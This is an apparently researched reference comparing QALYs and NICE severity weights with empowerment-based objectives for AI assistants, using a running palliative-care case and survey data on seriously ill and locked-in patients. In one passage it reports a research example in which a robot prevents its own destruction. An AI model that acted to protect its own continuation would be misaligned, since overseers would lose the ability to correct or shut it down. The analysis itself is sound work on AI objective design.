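Critics in palliative care argue that the QALY undervalues comfort at the end of life. Suppose good care raises a dying patient's health-state value from 0.2 to 0.7 for the last four weeks. The gain is 0.5 × 4/52, or about 0.04 QALYs, so 26 such patients would together gain one QALY. NICE's threshold would justify spending roughly £960 to £1,350 on each patient.

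Health economists debate whether "a QALY is still a QALY" at the end of life. One argument against this is that the last weeks of life are not interchangeable with other weeks. Harris observed that even a short and painful remission can matter greatly if it lets someone say goodbye, settle their affairs or make something worthwhile of their life as a whole. The Australians whom Peasgood and colleagues interviewed said much the same. The five questions on the EQ-5D-5L don't cover any of this, which is a reason to look for better questions, including those in capability measures.

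On the other hand, a small QALY total may be accurate, because four weeks is a short time. If the budget is fixed, paying more for a dying patient's week means paying less for someone else's, perhaps that of a patient who is in equal pain but will live for years.

NICE responds by giving extra weight to severe illness. It compares the QALYs that patients can expect under current care with those of people of the same age in the general population. NICE multiplies a treatment's gains by 1.2 if the shortfall is between 12 and 18 QALYs, and by 1.7 if it is 18 or more. Patients can also qualify by the proportion of expected QALYs they lose, and this test determines the weight in most decisions. It helps older patients, who may have fewer than 12 QALYs left to lose.

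The higher weight raises the dying patient's gain to about 0.065 QALYs, worth roughly £1,600 to £2,300. It does not reduce the disability penalty. If the two patients in the opening example are the same age and would both die without treatment, they have the same shortfall and get the same weight, so their gains become 10.2 and 17 QALYs instead of 6 and 10.

OHE reports that end-of-life treatments have lost priority since NICE replaced its end-of-life criteria with the severity weights, and its own research found that the weights poorly match the public's priorities. The weights multiply gains in length and quality of life by the same number, so they cannot reflect many people's preference for improving dying patients' quality of life over extending their lives.

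## How does an empowerment objective trade survival against suffering?

In QALYs, course B comes out ahead by 1.4 to 1.0. Empowerment reverses the order. Course A leaves the patient four distinguishable futures in each year, or 2 bits, and course B leaves eight, or 3 bits. Over the whole of each course, that makes:

- Course A: 5 years × 2 bits = 10 bit-years
- Course B: 2 years × 3 bits = 6 bit-years

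This calculation, like the later ones on the running case, is this reference's own.

Adding bits across years is equivalent to multiplying the number of possible futures in each year. If the patient on course A has four possible futures each year, two years can go in 4 × 4 = 16 ways and five years in 1,024 ways, which is 10 bits. Course B allows 8 × 8 = 64 histories, which is 6 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) defines empowerment over whole histories in this way. If an episode ends early, the paper fills the remaining time by repeating the last state. The three years after the patient's death on course B therefore each have only one possible continuation and add 0 bits.

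The original measure gives course B a lower score. Klyubin and colleagues looked mainly at what an agent can sense after a fixed number of steps, although they allowed for recording the whole sequence. With five steps of one year each, course B scores zero because the patient is dead by the end of the fifth year.

Course B would need more than 1,024 histories in two years, or more than 32 distinguishable futures a year, to score higher than course A in bit-years. The patient now has three independent yes-or-no choices and would need six, because five would give exactly 32 futures a year and only tie with course A.

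### Why the longer course wins

The patient's heavy symptoms affect this total only because they lead to hospital admissions, which rule out the visit abroad. It would stay at 10 bit-years even if the pain became extreme, as long as the patient kept the same options. A drug that removed the pain without restoring any options would also add nothing to the total.

The theory behind empowerment treats pain only as a means to an end. Salge, Glackin and Polani describe pain as a proxy for survival. A burned animal can't work out that fire might kill it, but it feels pain and moves away. They propose empowerment as another such proxy, which steers an organism towards states where it is ready for whatever comes. This reasonably explains why animals evolved to feel pain, but it gives no reason to relieve the pain of someone with an incurable illness, when the pain no longer helps them survive.

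The logarithm also favours course A, because halving a person's options lowers empowerment by only one bit. Over the two years that the courses share, course A's hospital admissions reduce it by 2 bits in total, while its three added years contribute 6. In QALYs, the better quality of course B over the shared years is worth 1.0, and the added years on course A are worth only 0.6. Counting futures without the logarithm would give course A 20 and course B 16, and course B would need only eleven futures a year to overtake course A.

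Channel capacity cannot be negative, so an added year never lowers the total. It raises the total whenever the patient has at least two distinguishable futures. If two courses offer the same choices each year, the longer one scores higher, however painful it is.

The result also depends on how detailed the description of the world is. If the description includes one more yes-or-no choice available to the patient on either course, such as whether to keep a diary, each year gains one bit. Course A rises from 10 to 15 bit-years and course B from 6 to 8, so extra detail widens the lead of the longer course. Much of that detail may not matter to anyone. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, people care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies, but capacity includes influence over both.

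An assistant that looked only one year ahead would choose course B, by 3 bits to 2. An assistant that gave less weight to later years would also choose course B, but only if each year counted for less than about 63% as much as the year before.

Some designers welcome the aversion to death. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, propose that a robot should choose its actions to maximise the empowerment of the person it works with. In one example, a computer-controlled companion in a video game shoots enemies who are about to kill the player. Rescuing someone from a bullet or a fall is easy to approve of, because the person normally wants to survive. Salge and Polani consider the method best suited to such immediate dangers and do not claim that it covers all of ethical behaviour. They tested nothing like a choice between years of treatment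 and a shorter life at home.

### From futures to goals

Heitzig and Potham replace channel capacity because it has no clear connection to whether people can attain their goals. Their goal-attainment power starts with a single possible goal, such as being at a daughter's wedding. They define a goal as the set of states of the world in which it is attained, and they calculate a person's capability C to attain it from any state:

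- C = 1 if the goal already holds.
- C = 0 if it does not hold and the world has reached a final state.
- Otherwise, C = γ × the average C of the states that may come next.

The average is over what could happen when the person is trying to reach this goal. The discount γ is slightly less than 1, so goals that take longer to reach count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the patient has an 80% chance of reaching the wedding in exactly three steps, C is 0.8 × 0.9³, or about 0.58.

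The system then combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

I = log₂ (sum of C^ζ over all goals)

The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, which gives extra weight to goals the person can attain reliably. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses that cover four outcomes. With ζ = 2, the certain outcomes give log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit, while the coin tosses give log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits, because the person can't rely on getting any of the four.

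Because of this exponent, some suffering does lower the patient's power. If flare-ups of pain keep ruining the patient's plans, so that each of eight goals has only a 71% chance of success, their power is log₂(8 × 0.71²), or about 2 bits, the same as if they had lost four of eight guaranteed goals. The formula also accounts for mistakes, and Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could estimate from observation how well a person is currently thinking. Relieving pain that clouds the patient's judgement would then raise their power. Steady pain would still have no effect on the patient's power if they could think clearly and keep appointments, and a painkiller that made them drowsy could reduce it.

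Two more steps turn individual power into an objective for the system. The first combines the power of everyone alive at one time into a present total P:

P = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people)

The other combines the totals for all later times into a long-term total L:

L = −log₂ (average of (sum of δ^t × 2^(−ηP) over time)^ρ)

Here t is the number of steps from now, δ is the system's own discount on the future, and the average is over the ways events might turn out. The remaining exponents express value judgements. A larger ξ gives more protection to the people with the least power, a larger η evens out power over time, and a larger ρ makes the system more averse to uncertainty. The system tends to choose actions that lead to a higher L, but does not always choose the one with the highest L, because the formulas may leave out something important about power.

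### Protecting the last choice

The minus signs make this objective behave very differently from a sum of bits. Suppose ξ is 1 and everyone can reach each of their attainable goals with certainty. A person with n such goals then adds 1/n to the sum inside P, and the system acts to keep that sum small. Taking away one of a person's two goals leaves a single fixed outcome and doubles their contribution from 1/2 to 1.

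To make up for this, the system would have to reduce someone else's contribution by more than 1/2. If the other person also starts with two goals, their contribution can approach zero but never reach it, however many goals they gain. One person's loss of their last choice therefore outweighs any gain to the other. Heitzig and Potham prove more generally (Corollary 4.1) that reducing one person's power from 1 bit to 0 cannot be offset by raising the power of k other people from 1 bit each to any level, as long as k is no more than 2^ξ − 1. This protects the last bit against gains to one other person if ξ is 1, and against gains to seven if ξ is 3.

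The protection is much weaker for people who have many options. Heitzig and Potham calculate that if ξ is 1, taking one option from someone who has many can be justified by giving two more to another person who has equally many. They accept that the strong version may look extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights, the idea that everyone should have some choices that no benefit to others can override.

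The corollary compares different people, but L treats different years of one person's life similarly. If a dead patient counts as having zero bits, each year lost to death is a year without the last bit. An idea meant to protect powerless people from powerful ones then becomes a strong reason to keep a patient alive.

### What does a dead patient score?

The running case is simple enough to work through. Assume that there is only one patient, that each year's futures are guaranteed goals, that all the exponents are 1 and that nothing is discounted. (Heitzig and Potham require some discounting and a ζ above 1, but ζ makes no difference when every C is 1 or 0.) The long-term total is then:

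L = −log₂ (sum of 1/n over the years)

where n is the number of goals the patient can attain in a year. A smaller sum gives a higher score.

Course A lasts all five years, so its sum is 5 × 1/4 = 1.25 and its score is about −0.32. Course B's two years of life add 2 × 1/8 = 0.25, and its score depends on how the three years after death are counted. If the dead patient has zero bits in each of those years, each year adds 1, so the sum is 3.25 and the score is about −1.70, which is lower than course A's. If the sum excludes those years, it stays at 0.25 and the score is 2.0, which is much higher than course A's.

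| How death enters the sum | Course A | Course B | Death today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero bits in every year until the end of year five | −0.32 | −1.70 | −2.32 |
| No entry after death | −0.32 | 2.00 | infinite |
| Zero bits once, at death, and then the sum ends | −1.17 | −0.32 | 0 |

Counting each year after death as zero favours survival even more than bit-years do. The three years after death add 3 to course B's sum, so its score cannot rise above about −1.58 however many goals the patient could attain in the first two years. Course A would still win if it left the patient only two goals a year, since its sum would be 2.5. On bit-years, course B would beat that version of course A by 6 to 5.

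Leaving the dead out has the opposite fault, because every year of life adds to the sum and so lowers the score. Stopping course B after one year would raise its score from 2 to 3, and dying today would score infinitely well because it leaves nothing to add up, even for a healthy person with thousands of options. Heitzig and Potham's own axioms explain why. They require that the total stay the same when a person with unlimited power is added, or a final state in which everyone has unlimited power. Leaving a dead person out therefore has the same effect as treating them as all-powerful.

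The 2026 paper and its appendices give no rule for scoring a dead person's power. Heitzig and Potham require every state of the world to satisfy at least one possible goal, which keeps individual power from falling below zero. If a dead patient's state satisfies exactly one goal, the patient has zero bits of power. The sum over time ends with the final state, so if that state is the patient's death, the formula gives the last row of the table, where death today scores 0, higher than both courses.

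Heitzig and Potham probably don't intend this. A fuller model would continue after the patient's death, with the family and the hospital staff. If the patient remained on the list of people, they would count as having zero bits in every later year. One of the paper's examples also treats destruction as a continuing loss, although it concerns the destruction of the robot. The destroyed state repeats forever, and the robot usually prevents its own destruction because the loss to the person it helps would be permanent. Heitzig and Potham also expect the system to withhold the means of self-harm from a person who is likely to use them, because that person would later have less power.

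An appendix offers an alternative that first calculates each person's lifetime power and then combines the results. The weight given to a person's future could then depend on their life expectancy, so that a short prognosis would reduce the importance of later years. This still does not settle what value to enter for the time after death. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that large-scale use would raise questions of population ethics and of who counts as human, but the question of who counts already arises with the single patient in the running case.

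Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop the requirement that every state satisfy a goal, so someone who cannot attain any goal has a power of minus infinity. They do not combine these scores over time. If L did, any course on which the patient died within the five years would score minus infinity, and course A would win because the patient would still be alive at the end of that period. If the calculation covered six years, it would include the patient's death on both courses, and both would score minus infinity.

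A plain sum of bits avoids the problem because adding zero gives the same total as adding nothing. Heitzig and Potham list a plain sum among the ways to add up power over time, but choose the other form to discourage large swings in power from one period to another. With a plain sum, course A would again come out ahead, 10 to 6.

Extreme pain on course A would not change any figure in the table if the patient's goals remained just as attainable. Where course B ranks higher, it does so because it is shorter, and it would still rank higher if the two years at home were agony.

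### Goals that come true anyway

Goal-attainment power also differs from influence in a way that affects the score of the dead. C measures the probability that a goal comes true while the person pursues it, whether or not the pursuit makes a difference. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a robot can carry out task A or task B. If it just carries out task A, the person has no choice, but one of the person's possible goals still counts as attained. The result is log₂ 1 = 0 bits, which seems right for someone without a choice.

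Real events often satisfy several goals at once. Suppose that, whatever the patient does, the daughter will finish her training, the brother will keep the family house, the evening class will find a new teacher and the garden will flower. If the system lists these as four separate goals, a patient who can do nothing still scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits. So does a patient who has died, provided the goals come true after the death and the system still counts the person.

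Counting these four goals after death does not by itself reverse the ranking, because the patient also has them while alive. With the four added to every year, course A has eight goals a year, and course B has twelve while the patient lives and four after death. Course A then scores about 0.68 and course B about 0.13, so the gap narrows from 1.38 to 0.55. How much lower death scores than life would depend partly on how many separate goals a programmer had listed for the garden.

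A designer could instead make some states score worse than death by giving the dead a fixed positive score. If being dead counted as 2 bits and nothing else changed, course B would score 0 and course A −0.32, the same as dying today. But the states worse than death would be those with fewer than four attainable goals, whether or not the person was suffering. A contented person who could move only their eyes might score below death, while someone in agony with eight attainable goals would score above it.

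## What do seriously ill patients choose between longer life and comfort?

We have so far ranked courses A and B without considering the patient's own preference. Researchers have offered similar choices to thousands of seriously ill people, and no single ranking suits them all. Some would give up a year of life to avoid dying in intensive care, while others, in hospital and close to death, would not give up a month of life to be well. The answers vary partly because people's preferences differ and partly because of how researchers word their questions.

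### Treatments that patients would refuse

For *Understanding the treatment preferences of seriously ill patients* (2002), Fried, Bradley and colleagues asked 226 people aged 60 or over, whose cancer, heart failure or chronic lung disease limited their life expectancy, whether they would accept treatment if they would die without it. Almost everyone (98.7%) would accept a treatment with little burden that restored their current health. Of these people, 11.2% would refuse it if it involved a heavy burden of hospital time, tests and invasive procedures, 74.4% if it left them with severe functional impairment, and 88.8% if it left them with cognitive impairment.

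The burdensome treatment in the questionnaire ended with a return to current health, whereas the symptoms and admissions of course A continue for five years. The 11.2% is therefore not an estimate of how many patients would refuse course A.

The researchers also varied the odds of a bad outcome. Fewer people accepted treatment when the risk was impairment than when it was death, which suggests that many considered severe impairment worse than dying. Empowerment cannot represent this judgement because no state can score lower than being dead.

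A much larger survey separated pain from loss of function. Skolarus, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Life‐Prolonging Treatment Preferences and Their Association With Health Care Utilization*, analysed answers from 5,373 Americans aged 65 or over, who imagined being seriously ill at the end of their lives. In one scenario they were in constant, severe pain but could think and function as before. In the other they felt no pain but could not speak, walk or recognise anyone. About 26% would accept life-prolonging treatment in the pain scenario and 15% in the disability scenario, and 69% would refuse it in both.

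Loss of function therefore deterred more people than pain did, as an objective that counts options would predict. But about 74% would also refuse treatment in the pain scenario, even though they would keep their abilities and their life would score about as highly on empowerment as a painless one. Most of these people were imagining an illness they did not have, which matters a good deal.

### States that patients rate as worse than death

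For *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses* (2016), Emily Rubin, a hospital physician, and her colleagues interviewed 180 inpatients aged 60 or over with advanced cancer, heart failure or lung disease. The patients rated health states one at a time on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death". Almost 70% rated incontinence, or reliance on a breathing tube, as bad as death or worse, according to Quartz's *Four things dying people agree are as bad as or worse than death*.

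The result for incontinence is hard to capture with either measure. The EQ-5D-5L has no question about incontinence, and empowerment would change little because an incontinent person can still reach most of the futures they could reach before.

In *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a post for CHIBE, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, Rubin warns against taking the ratings literally. A patient who hears only the word "incontinence" may picture a general collapse of body and mind, or may focus on that one problem and forget everything else in life. Most of those interviewed were not living in the states they rated, and people often adapt to what they once thought intolerable. Rubin still thinks doctors and researchers should pay more attention to avoiding such states, not only to avoiding death.

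In a German study, people who needed care at home found their own health much more livable than severe states they were asked to imagine. Jaschke, Schnakenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring patients' medical treatment preferences in advance care planning*, interviewed 80 people, most of them with at least substantial limitations. Only 2.5% thought life in their current health was barely livable or not livable at all, but more than 60% thought this about each of four imagined states, including advanced dementia and paralysis after a stroke. Their wish for treatments such as resuscitation and artificial feeding averaged 11.6 points out of 20 in their current health and 3.9 if they had an incurable brain tumour.

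*End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, a review of studies of older people with several illnesses, similarly found that most would accept resuscitation or ventilation, or continue dialysis, in their current health. Fewer would if they imagined being terminally ill or dependent on others.

### How much time patients would give up

*Health values of the seriously ill* reports time trade-off results from SUPPORT, a study of seriously ill patients in American teaching hospitals. The 1,438 patients, who had a projected death rate of 50% within six months, were asked about their current health. On average, they thought a year in that health was as good as 8.8 months in excellent health, a value of 0.73. The median was 0.92, so half of them would give up a month at most. More than a third (34.8%) would give up no time, while 9.0% would exchange the whole year for two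 weeks or less of excellent health.

Very old patients traded even less. *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* (Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues, 1998) found an average time trade-off value of 0.81 among 414 patients. Only 30.7% described their quality of life as excellent or very good, but 68.6% would give up no more than one month in twelve for excellent health. The correlation between the two answers was just 0.28, so patients' quality-of-life ratings explained about 8% of the variation in the time trade-off. Doctors can therefore infer little from a patient's rating about how much time that patient would trade for better health.

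Illness does not by itself make people more willing to trade length of life for better health. *Trading years for perfect health* (Ayalon and King-Kallimanis, 2010) found that a national sample of older Americans equated ten years in imperfect health with 6.86 years in perfect health, a value of about 0.69. That is slightly lower than either hospital average, although the comparison is rough because this sample traded years and the hospital patients traded months.

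When patients cannot speak for themselves, doctors usually turn to a relative or other surrogate. The typical surrogate in SUPPORT overestimated how willing the patient was to give up time. On average, surrogates put the patient's value 0.08 too low, equivalent to about one month in a year. For patients over 80, the average error was smaller, at 0.05, but one surrogate in five was too low by at least three months in a year. These comparisons could not include patients too ill to be interviewed, for whom surrogates most often decide.

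### A year of life to avoid intensive care

In a study published in 2020, Rubin's team gave 180 seriously ill hospital patients a different choice, asking them to imagine having at most five more years to live. According to *Seriously ill patients prefer shorter life to death in ICU, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, one future lasted all five years and ended in intensive care after three weeks on a ventilator. The other lasted four years and ended at home, with pain relief as needed. Most patients (86%) preferred the shorter future, and only about 11% were unwilling to give up any time. NEJM Clinician reports that 58% of the patients had already been in intensive care at least once.

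A QALY calculation can hardly reproduce this choice. If ordinary life has a value of 0.7 in both futures and only the three weeks on the ventilator differ, those weeks would need a value below about −11 to justify giving up the fifth year. The lowest value in the UK value set is −0.567. The longer future also included three hospital admissions. Even if these added nine weeks that were just as bad, the value of all twelve weeks would have to be below −2.3.

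The patients seem to have cared about how their lives ended as well as how much good and bad time their lives contained. Some may also have thought the fifth year too distant to matter, as did some of the Australians Peasgood and colleagues interviewed. An empowerment objective would favour the longer future, because three weeks on a ventilator would take away far fewer of the patient's options than losing a year would.

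### Cancer patients on both sides

Patients with pancreatic cancer put length of life first. Lansbergen, Smith and colleagues surveyed 165 Dutch patients with early-stage disease and 62 with late-stage disease for *Patient preferences for pancreatic cancer treatment (PERSEUS)* (2025). In each question, patients chose among two hypothetical treatments and basic care that would relieve symptoms without extending life.

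Both groups strongly preferred treatment on average, although individuals varied widely. In the early-stage group, life expectancy mattered 3.2 times as much as daily functioning, the next most important feature. In the late-stage group, it mattered 4.6 times as much as gut symptoms. Late-stage patients would still want 4.7 extra months of life to accept a treatment that slightly worsened their gut symptoms and daily functioning and carried a 30% risk of side effects requiring hospital care.

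By contrast, in Thomsen, Trigui and colleagues (2026), *Living longer or living better*, 53.0% of 202 German survivors of head and neck cancer put quality of life first, 21.8% put length first and 25.2% had no clear preference. Among people over 70, 63.3% preferred quality and 12.7% preferred length. The gap was smaller among those with more advanced cancer, with 61.2% preferring quality and 10.6% preferring length in stage I, compared with 49.0% and 24.5% in stage IV.

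The home-care patients whom Jaschke and colleagues interviewed had the clearest preference. Of those who answered, 76.6% preferred care that might shorten their lives but would be less likely to cause major health problems.

Martin, Banks and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment decision-making and quality of life versus length of life preferences*, reviewed 14 studies that included older people with early, potentially curable cancer. Only four directly examined quality against length, and three of those found that quality came first overall. The trades that patients accepted differed greatly in size:

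| Patients | What they would give up | What they would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Oesophageal cancer | 16% in five-year survival | Avoiding removal of the oesophagus |
| Prostate cancer | Up to 3.1% in five-year survival | Return to normal activities one month sooner, or 1% better urinary or sexual function |
| Prostate cancer, aged over 70 | About one year of life expectancy | A lower radiation dose, with less risk of severe bowel or urinary problems |

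In the last of these studies, 86% of the older men chose the lower dose, compared with 59% of younger men. Age alone may not explain the gap, because the lower dose could shorten a younger man's life by up to four years.

Differences between the samples account for some of the disagreement. Most of the pancreatic patients had already had treatment, and people who have chosen a treatment tend to defend the choice. Most Dutch patients with this cancer receive no treatment against it, and Lansbergen and colleagues acknowledge that such patients were hard to reach. Almost nine in ten of the head and neck patients were free of tumours, so they were not about to choose between longer life and comfort. The German home-care sample was small, and nearly four in five participants had already completed an advance-care document.

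### How the question shapes the answer

The pancreatic cancer experiment measured a feature's importance as the difference in appeal between its best and worst versions, so the result depends on which versions the researchers included. In the early-stage survey, life expectancy ranged from 6 to 24 months, whereas daily functioning ranged only from unchanged to clearly worse. If the longest life expectancy offered had been 12 months, it would have been about 1.5 times as important as functioning, not 3.2 times, based on the study's coefficients. The experiment did not include pain as a feature, and some participants said it was missing.

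The German home-care survey had the opposite weakness, because its question didn't specify how much longer patients would live or how hard the treatment would be. A person can prefer gentler care in general and still accept a month of hard treatment to live two years longer.

In the head and neck survey, some people held both attitudes at once. About 61% mostly or completely agreed that they would accept a treatment that was hard to bear for even a one percent better chance of living longer. About 66% agreed that they would prefer a treatment that emphasised quality of life if a burdensome one might not extend their lives. At least a quarter of respondents therefore agreed with both statements. Thomsen and colleagues grouped people by subtracting each person's average score for length from their average score for quality, so the 53% depends on which statements the questionnaire contained.

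Details unrelated to symptoms also change the answers. In *Sick but satisfied*, Dolan, Kavetsos and Tsuchiya (2013) added a level of satisfaction with life or health to descriptions of ill health. People were more likely to choose a longer life in poor health if the description included high satisfaction, and more likely to choose a shorter life in full health if it included low satisfaction. An ordinary EQ-5D description doesn't mention satisfaction, so people have to guess how satisfied they would be.

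*Does context matter?* compared valuations of health states described with and without a palliative setting, in which the person had three months to live and limited support. Adding this setting raised the share of states valued as worse than dead from 12.2% to 24.6% in the UK, from 15.5% to 32.5% in Australia and from 5.3% to 14.7% in Ireland. The standard UK value set does not include this setting, so it may not show how people would value the same symptoms when close to death.

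*Intuitive vs deliberative approaches to making decisions about life support* randomly assigned hospital patients to answer by intuition or after deliberation. For a future serious illness, 45% of the deliberating group and 30% of the intuitive group favored a palliative approach, but the plausible range for the difference ran from 1 to 29 percentage points. Deliberation did not make patients more certain or bring their decisions closer to their own ratings of the health states. The researchers concluded that it had not improved the decisions.

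### Whether preferences last

In *Changes in Preferences for Life-Sustaining Treatment Among Older Persons with Advanced Illness* (2007), Fried, Van Ness and colleagues followed the 226 patients for up to two years. The proportion willing to have treatment at a given risk barely changed, and patients still differed widely in how much risk they would accept. Willingness to have burdensome treatment, or to risk severe cognitive disability, fell slightly over time. People with greater disability, a poorer quality of life or a shorter expected life were less willing.

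An average can stay steady while individuals change their minds in opposite directions, so researchers also track individuals, and some find that most keep the same preferences. In *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), a Spanish study of 85 older people, 86% kept the same treatment preferences for 18 months. Physician's Weekly reports similar figures from the American survey that Skolarus and colleagues used. Of the people who rejected life-prolonging treatment in 2012, 92% gave the same answer about severe disability in 2018, and 86% about severe pain.

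*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of 5,711 seriously ill patients. In ten of the studies, more than half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once.

This way of counting makes preferences look unstable. Suppose people's real preferences never change but one answer in ten is a mistake. If the first answer is correct, a single later interview will wrongly show a change for 10% of people, and six later interviews will do so for about 47%. Murali and colleagues found more change in studies with more interviews, and they used the highest estimate when a study gave several.

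But slips do not explain everything, because in one reviewed study patients who felt hopeless were more likely to move towards improving their quality of life, and in another, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. *Prognostic Awareness and Discussions of Incurability*, a study of advanced lung cancer, found that the share of patients preferring to extend life, even if it meant more pain, was 27% at first and 33% three months later. At the later interview, after adjustment for other differences, the odds of this preference were about 0.4 times as high among patients who understood their prognosis as among those who did not.

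The wish for a longer life also seems less stable than the wish for comfort. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. At each interview, between 32% and 43% rated extending life as important. Over the study, 61% gave consistent answers about extending life, compared with 86% about comfort.

People also change their minds about whether a state is worse than death. According to *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time*, a quarter to a third of the people who had rated states such as coma or uncontrolled pain as worse than death later rated them as better. If such a person had refused treatment in advance based on the earlier rating, they could be left to die when they would now prefer to live.

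### When the healthy become ill

Healthy people usually expect illness to be worse than patients find it. In studies cited in *Decision-making strategies*, healthy people valued life on dialysis at 0.39, while dialysis patients valued it at 0.56. People without a colostomy valued life with one at 0.80, compared with 0.92 among people who had one. The gap narrows when researchers prompt healthy people to think about how they might adapt, which suggests that they otherwise overlook adaptation.

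Healthy people also expect to want comfort-focused care more often than patients do. In *Therapy preferences in melanoma treatment*, 70% of healthy people would choose palliative care if they had no prospect of a cure, compared with 57% of patients with melanoma, a skin cancer. When they imagined being the doctor, 83% of healthy people and 53% of patients would choose it. The SUPPORT patients who survived became less willing to trade away time, and their average value rose by 0.08 over six months.

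These findings do not establish that everyone puts survival first once ill. The dialysis, colostomy and melanoma figures compare different people, not the same people before and after falling ill. The SUPPORT increase covers only survivors, some of whom had probably recovered from an acute crisis. Among the patients Fried and colleagues followed, declining health was associated with less willingness to have treatment. Experience of a treatment can also put people off it. In *Intensive care decision‐making, survival and dying well*, former intensive-care patients wanted to survive but were reluctant to go through that care again, and one would not repeat those days for any money.

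### One exchange rate for everyone

Course A lasts five years and course B lasts two, so a patient who values a year of A at more than 0.4 years in full health should choose A, even if B's two years were in perfect health. At least three-quarters of the SUPPORT patients valued their current state at 0.63 or more. These patients would all choose A if it felt like their current state and if they would give up the same share of five years as of one year for better health. Under the same assumptions, the 9.0% who gave the lowest values would consider five years of A worth at most about ten weeks of excellent health.

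The running case's value of 0.2 for course A would be wrong for most of the first group and far too high for the second. Using SUPPORT's average of 0.73 instead would be wrong for different patients. Few patients were near that average, since half had values of 0.92 or more.

Empowerment also implies an exchange rate between length and quality of life, but the rate does not come from asking patients. If course B provides 3 bits a year and course A provides 2, one year at home on B counts the same as eighteen months in and out of hospital on A. This rate is the same for a patient who would not give up a day and one who would exchange a year for a fortnight. An assistant could not tell these patients apart by counting their options, and their quality-of-life ratings would help little. It would have to ask them, make sure they understood their prognosis, and ask again when their condition or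 preferences changed.

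## How good is life for people who have lost almost all movement?

People with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but cannot speak or move their limbs. Most can still communicate by blinking and moving their eyes up and down. The condition is a hard test for both measures because many people who live with it rate their lives as good, despite having lost most of what empowerment measures and much of what the EQ-5D covers.

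The usual cause is a stroke in the brainstem, which cuts the pathways from the brain to the muscles. People with the classic form can only blink and move their eyes up and down. Those with the incomplete form can also move something else, perhaps a finger or the head, and those with the total form cannot move even their eyes. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common kind of motor neurone disease, can lead to the same state more slowly. Most patients with ALS who live that long depend on a ventilator that pumps air through an opening in the windpipe.

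Conversation is slow. *Comparison of eye tracking, electrooculography and an auditory brain-computer interface* describes how a Norwegian man with ALS spelled out words. A carer held up a frame printed with groups of letters, and he looked at the group he wanted. The carer then read the letters in that group aloud until the man twitched his left eyebrow.

### What locked-in people report

In 2008, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues invited 168 members of a French patients' association to fill in a questionnaire, and 91 (54%) replied (*A survey on self-assessed well-being*, 2011). The researchers excluded 26 who had skipped questions about quality of life. The remaining 65 had been locked in for a median of eight years. They rated their present life on a scale from −5, as bad as the worst period they had ever known, to +5, as good as the best period before the illness.

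Forty-seven of the 65 (72%) rated themselves zero or above, which the researchers counted as happy. Their median was +3. The other 18 (28%) were generally very unhappy, with a median of −4. They were more anxious than the happy group, had been locked in for less time and were less likely to have recovered any speech. They were also less satisfied with their recreation, mobility and ability to deal with events. Income, religion and having a partner made no clear difference. Together, the factors studied explained only 38% of the variation in happiness.

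Four of the 59 people who answered the question (7%) wished for euthanasia, which was illegal in France. But 58% did not want resuscitation if their heart stopped, including about half of the happy group, so a person can be content with life and not want doctors to prolong it by every means. In a 2007 survey of the same association, reported in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015), 67% did want resuscitation, so the figure may depend on the wording or on who replied.

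The 72% figure probably overstates how many people with the condition are happy. More than half of the 65 people included had recovered some speech and 70% some limb movement, and carers helped them to answer. People who skipped the quality-of-life questions were in more pain than those who answered. Even if everyone missing from the results were unhappy, 47 of 168 people, or 28%, would still have called themselves happy.

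Two studies of locked-in patients with ALS used a questionnaire in which people name the five areas of life that matter most to them, weight them by importance and say how satisfied they are with each. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019) visited patients in Poland for *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*. Aust, Linse and colleagues (2022) visited patients in Germany for *Quality of life and mental health in the locked-in-state*. All the German patients had eye-tracking computers, which let a person type by looking at letters on a screen.

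| | Poland | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 19 | 15 |
| Daily users of an eye-tracking computer | 1 | 15 |
| Median satisfaction with chosen areas of life (0 to 100) | 66 | 66.1 |
| Median rating of life as a whole | 1 (from −5 to +5) | 4 (from 0 to 10) |
| Clinically relevant depression | 26% | 20% |
| Would choose invasive ventilation again | 17 of 17 users | 9 of 11 users |

The German patients mostly named family, partners and friends. Patients who named their partner gave a median satisfaction of 100 for that area, while those who named physical health gave it a median of 50. Patients' ratings of their life as a whole were much lower. But their partners, who were not ill, rated their own lives about the same on both scales.

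Much less is known about people who cannot move even their eyes. Undark's *Locked-in Syndrome and the Misplaced Presumption of Misery* (2022) describes a man in this state who used a brain implant to ask for curry, music and films with his child. In a video that one of the researchers showed the magazine, he answered that he was rarely sad and that his life had meaning. Other scientists dispute that research group's work, and few such patients have implants. *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome* describes two patients with ALS who had stopped communicating, possibly because they were no longer conscious.

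### The disability paradox

In *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) asked why many people with serious and persistent disabilities report a good or excellent quality of life when most outsiders think their daily lives are undesirable. They interviewed 153 disabled people, and 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities reported a good or excellent quality of life. In the interviews, both good and poor ratings seemed to depend on balance between body, mind and spirit, and on relationships with other people.

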